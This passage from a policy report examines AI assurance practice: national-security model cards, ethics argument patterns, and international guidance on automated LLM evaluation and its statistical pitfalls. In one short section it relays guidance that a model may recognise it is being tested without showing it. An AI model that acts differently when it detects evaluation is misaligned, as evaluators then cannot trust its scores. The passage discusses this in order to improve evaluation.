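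A portfolio of techniques is more flexible, which matters when somebody else built the system, because suppliers have their own methods and an agency may have to accept good evidence in a form it wouldn't have chosen. The right technique also depends on which stages the agency controls. An agency that controls only the use of a finished product can attack it to look for weaknesses, and one that also controls the design can require the designers to follow a security standard.

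A portfolio lets a supplier choose the test that makes its product look best. Suppose a portfolio contains four approved fairness tests, and an unfair tool passes each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A supplier that runs all four on an unfair tool has about a 34 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to submit. A fair tool that passes each test with probability 0.9 is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio of a submitted pass therefore falls from 9 to about 2.9. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the test, or by requiring the supplier to name one before running any.

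Powell and Oswald proposed, as a compromise, a short, approved list of techniques for national security, with guidance on how to choose among them and completed assurance cases as examples. They left the list to later work. This is a serious gap, because the list was meant to supply much of their main remedy for cards full of opinion, a set of rules on what counts as good evidence.

The UK government's cross-departmental testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets a minimum baseline of testing for AI that affects the public, and departments can adapt it to their own needs. For loan tools, a baseline might require every developer to report wrongful rejections, broken down by sex, at the cut-off each bank uses. Each bank could then add tests for its own applicants.

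### Did anyone adopt the framework?

There is no clear public sign that the security agencies adopted the 2024 template. The UK government lists it in its online portfolio of AI assurance techniques, but a listing is not evidence of use. The entry, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, is presented as a case study, but it describes the proposal and its expected benefits rather than an agency's experience with it. It acknowledges that the approach needs a lot of organisational capacity and depends on suppliers who may not want to share information.

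*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews held between August and October 2025. It uses Powell and Oswald's definition of AI assurance, so at least the vocabulary had spread. It describes national security organisations that use model cards, standard sets of questions and ethics panels, and do most of this work in-house. One of the tools is Bailo, a repository for models and model cards from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, in which each card gets a technical review and a policy review.

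All this resembles parts of the 2024 framework, but Powell and Oswald had described Bailo and its two reviews as existing practice, so the resemblance may only show that they learned from the agencies. Karner and colleagues also list internal system cards among current and potential approaches, but cite other work for the idea.

Defence has moved in the same direction. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises a handbook from the MOD's Defence AI Centre that contains templates for short model cards and uses system cards as a "single source of truth" about system-level risks. Whittaker mentions no link between the handbook and the 2024 template. Answering a parliamentary question, the minister Pollard (2025, *Defence*) confirmed that AI bought from outside the ministry must give the same level of assurance as AI built within it. That rule gives suppliers a strong reason to fill in whatever card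 the MOD prefers.

The general idea has spread among British defence and security organisations, which want structured documents and recorded reviews. It is not known whether Powell and Oswald caused any of this. The agencies could answer the question by publishing which template they use, since a blank form contains nothing about their operations.

### Argument patterns and shared platforms

A team can also reuse the reasoning in an assurance case. An argument pattern is a template of claims and types of evidence, to be filled in for a particular system. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, built one from four principles of medical ethics. In outline, with blanks in capitals, it looks like this:

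- Goal: the use of SYSTEM for PURPOSE in CONTEXT is ethically acceptable.
  - Beneficence: the use benefits the AFFECTED GROUPS.
  - Non-maleficence: the use causes them no unjustified harm.
  - Respect for autonomy: the use respects their capacity to live and act by their own reasons.
  - Justice: benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly across the groups.
  - Supporting principle, transparency: people can see how the system works and how its owners reached their conclusions about it.

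The claim about justice depends on the other three, because nobody can judge whether benefits and risks are distributed fairly without first finding out who gets them. Porter and colleagues call a use ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to it.

The bank's existing case covers only a small part of this pattern. Its claims about men and women belong under justice. To fill in the rest, the bank would have to ask whether applicants gain anything from the tool, such as a faster decision, and whether they can ask for a person to decide instead. It would also have to name the affected groups, which might include older applicants, whom its case so far leaves out. A pattern is useful mainly because it helps an organisation consider such questions before a critic raises them.

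A pattern leaves its questions for users to answer. Two banks could use the same pattern and produce diagrams of the same shape, even if one accepted a gap of two percentage points and the other accepted ten. Porter and colleagues warn users not to work through the pattern mechanically, and want the people affected to help fill it in and check it. Their worked example, a hypothetical robot taxi service, shows how to use the pattern but can't show whether teams that use it find more problems. They list trials on real cases as a next step.

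Shared platforms make it easier to find and copy such work. The Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is an open-source tool for building assurance cases as diagrams and sharing them. GCHQ has released Bailo's code for others to use. Powell and Oswald wanted such platforms to give suppliers and agencies separate workspaces, so that each could edit and review a card as the system changed.

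When text is easy to copy, people may think less about what they report. A government interviewee told Powell and Oswald that software which fills in model cards automatically "takes the responsibility away from people" to consider what else they should report. This seems to have happened with the environmental sections of many Hugging Face cards. Platforms could reduce the problem by marking which text the author wrote and which came with the template.

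### How practice becomes official guidance

The clearest recent example of the last step comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and it used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In December 2025 the network's US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, hosted a meeting in San Diego on automated tests of AI models. NIST (2026) reported that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. In July 2026 the network completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which builds on that draft. This international guidance was finished about seven months after the San Diego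 meeting, whereas an ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years. However, it is only guidance, so nobody can certify that an evaluator conforms to it.

The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software, often another language model, grade the answers. It advises them to:

- decide before testing what they want to measure and why, and explain why the chosen test measures it;
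- record the model's version, its provider, all settings and the version of the test code;
- keep full logs of the model's answers and of the automated grader's judgements;
- compare the automated grades with human ones on a representative sample;
- report margins of error;
- report any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test.

Evidence gathered this way would answer many of the bank's questions about a score. The last item fills a gap in STREAM, the earlier reporting standard for biological and chemical tests. NAAIMES adds that a model may recognise a test without showing it, so a lack of visible signs is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

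NAAIMES also explains a mistake that outsiders could easily miss. Evaluators often try several prompts to get a model's best performance, and the mistake is to do this on the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best result will, on average, report about 62 per cent, with the extra 12 points due to luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

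The document helps an evaluator establish a measured claim about what happened in a test, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results to reach a useful claim about the world. It also excludes tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Frontier developers' most important safety claims depend heavily on these kinds of evidence.

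In February, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that the network's members agreed on the need to evaluate whole systems as well as models, but not yet on how to do it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing whole systems. Canada's institute has argued that testers should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold details that could help attackers or contaminate the test. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

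NIST is also trying to speed up the development of formal standards. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, it collects suggestions from the public, writes a preliminary text and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. People who can't afford to join a standards committee can therefore comment while the text is still easy to change, although the committee can rewrite it afterwards. The first topics include the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems.

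Britain has concentrated on the firms that produce evidence. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. DSIT wants independent firms, still a small part of that market, to do more of the work. These figures don't measure the quality of the assurance sold. Karner and colleagues found that government buyers struggle to tell good providers from poor ones, partly because no certification exists for providers, and recommend creating it. Certification would help the bank choose a laboratory, but the bank would still have to check what the laboratory tested.

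### The risk of settling on weak practice

Sharing could spread a weak method as easily as a good one. For example, the 2024 system card lists compliance with "international standards on AI security" as evidence of security, and names ISO/IEC 42001. That is a management system standard, and a certificate under it doesn't show that a product can resist an attack. A single agency that made this mistake would misjudge a few suppliers, but if the whole sector used the template, every agency could make it, and each might feel reassured because the others had done the same.

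Rules of thumb can spread in the same way. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's questions for adjusting prompts and settings, and only 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. On a test with 200 questions, that could leave as few as 40 for the final score. A score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 7 for all 200 questions. NAAIMES explains in a footnote that the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage, but people tend to copy numbers into templates without their footnotes.

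NAAIMES warns that automating evaluations can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they want to know. Its first guidance covers automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. That is a practical choice, but it means the easiest evidence to produce is also the first to get an international guide. Buyers may come to expect that evidence and forget to ask for other kinds.

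Common practice may also favour large firms. Two industry experts raised this concern with Powell and Oswald, who warn that high costs could leave start-ups behind. Large developers also have more influence over guidance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices together. These companies know the most about testing frontier models, but they also have an interest in guidance that endorses what they already do.

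The usual argument for common practice is a strong one: without it, nobody can compare the evidence. The Evaluation Cards database showed that different organisations can publish different scores for the same test, and missing settings make it hard to find out why. In the three model reports that analysts graded against STREAM, each developer reported something the others omitted. A shared template can even help a small firm, which might otherwise have to answer a different questionnaire for every customer.

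Results can be comparable and still misleading, as they would be if every lender used a fairness test that missed the same problem. It therefore seems sensible to standardise the reporting of basic facts first, such as the version tested, the settings, the number of questions and who ran the test. This carries little risk, because readers will need those facts whatever the test. Agreement on the tests themselves should come later, and agreement on pass marks later still, after someone has checked that the results predict performance in real use.

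According to NAAIMES, evaluators running a single test should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money start with a light test and go deeper only if the result could change a decision. A template that allowed this would be easier for start-ups than one that required every test from every supplier.

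Shared methods also need a way to replace weak tests. Whoever maintains a template can give each required test a review date and let users submit a better test at any time. During a changeover, suppliers could run the old and new tests side by side for a year. Buyers would then see how the scores relate, so they could use the better test and still compare results with last year's.
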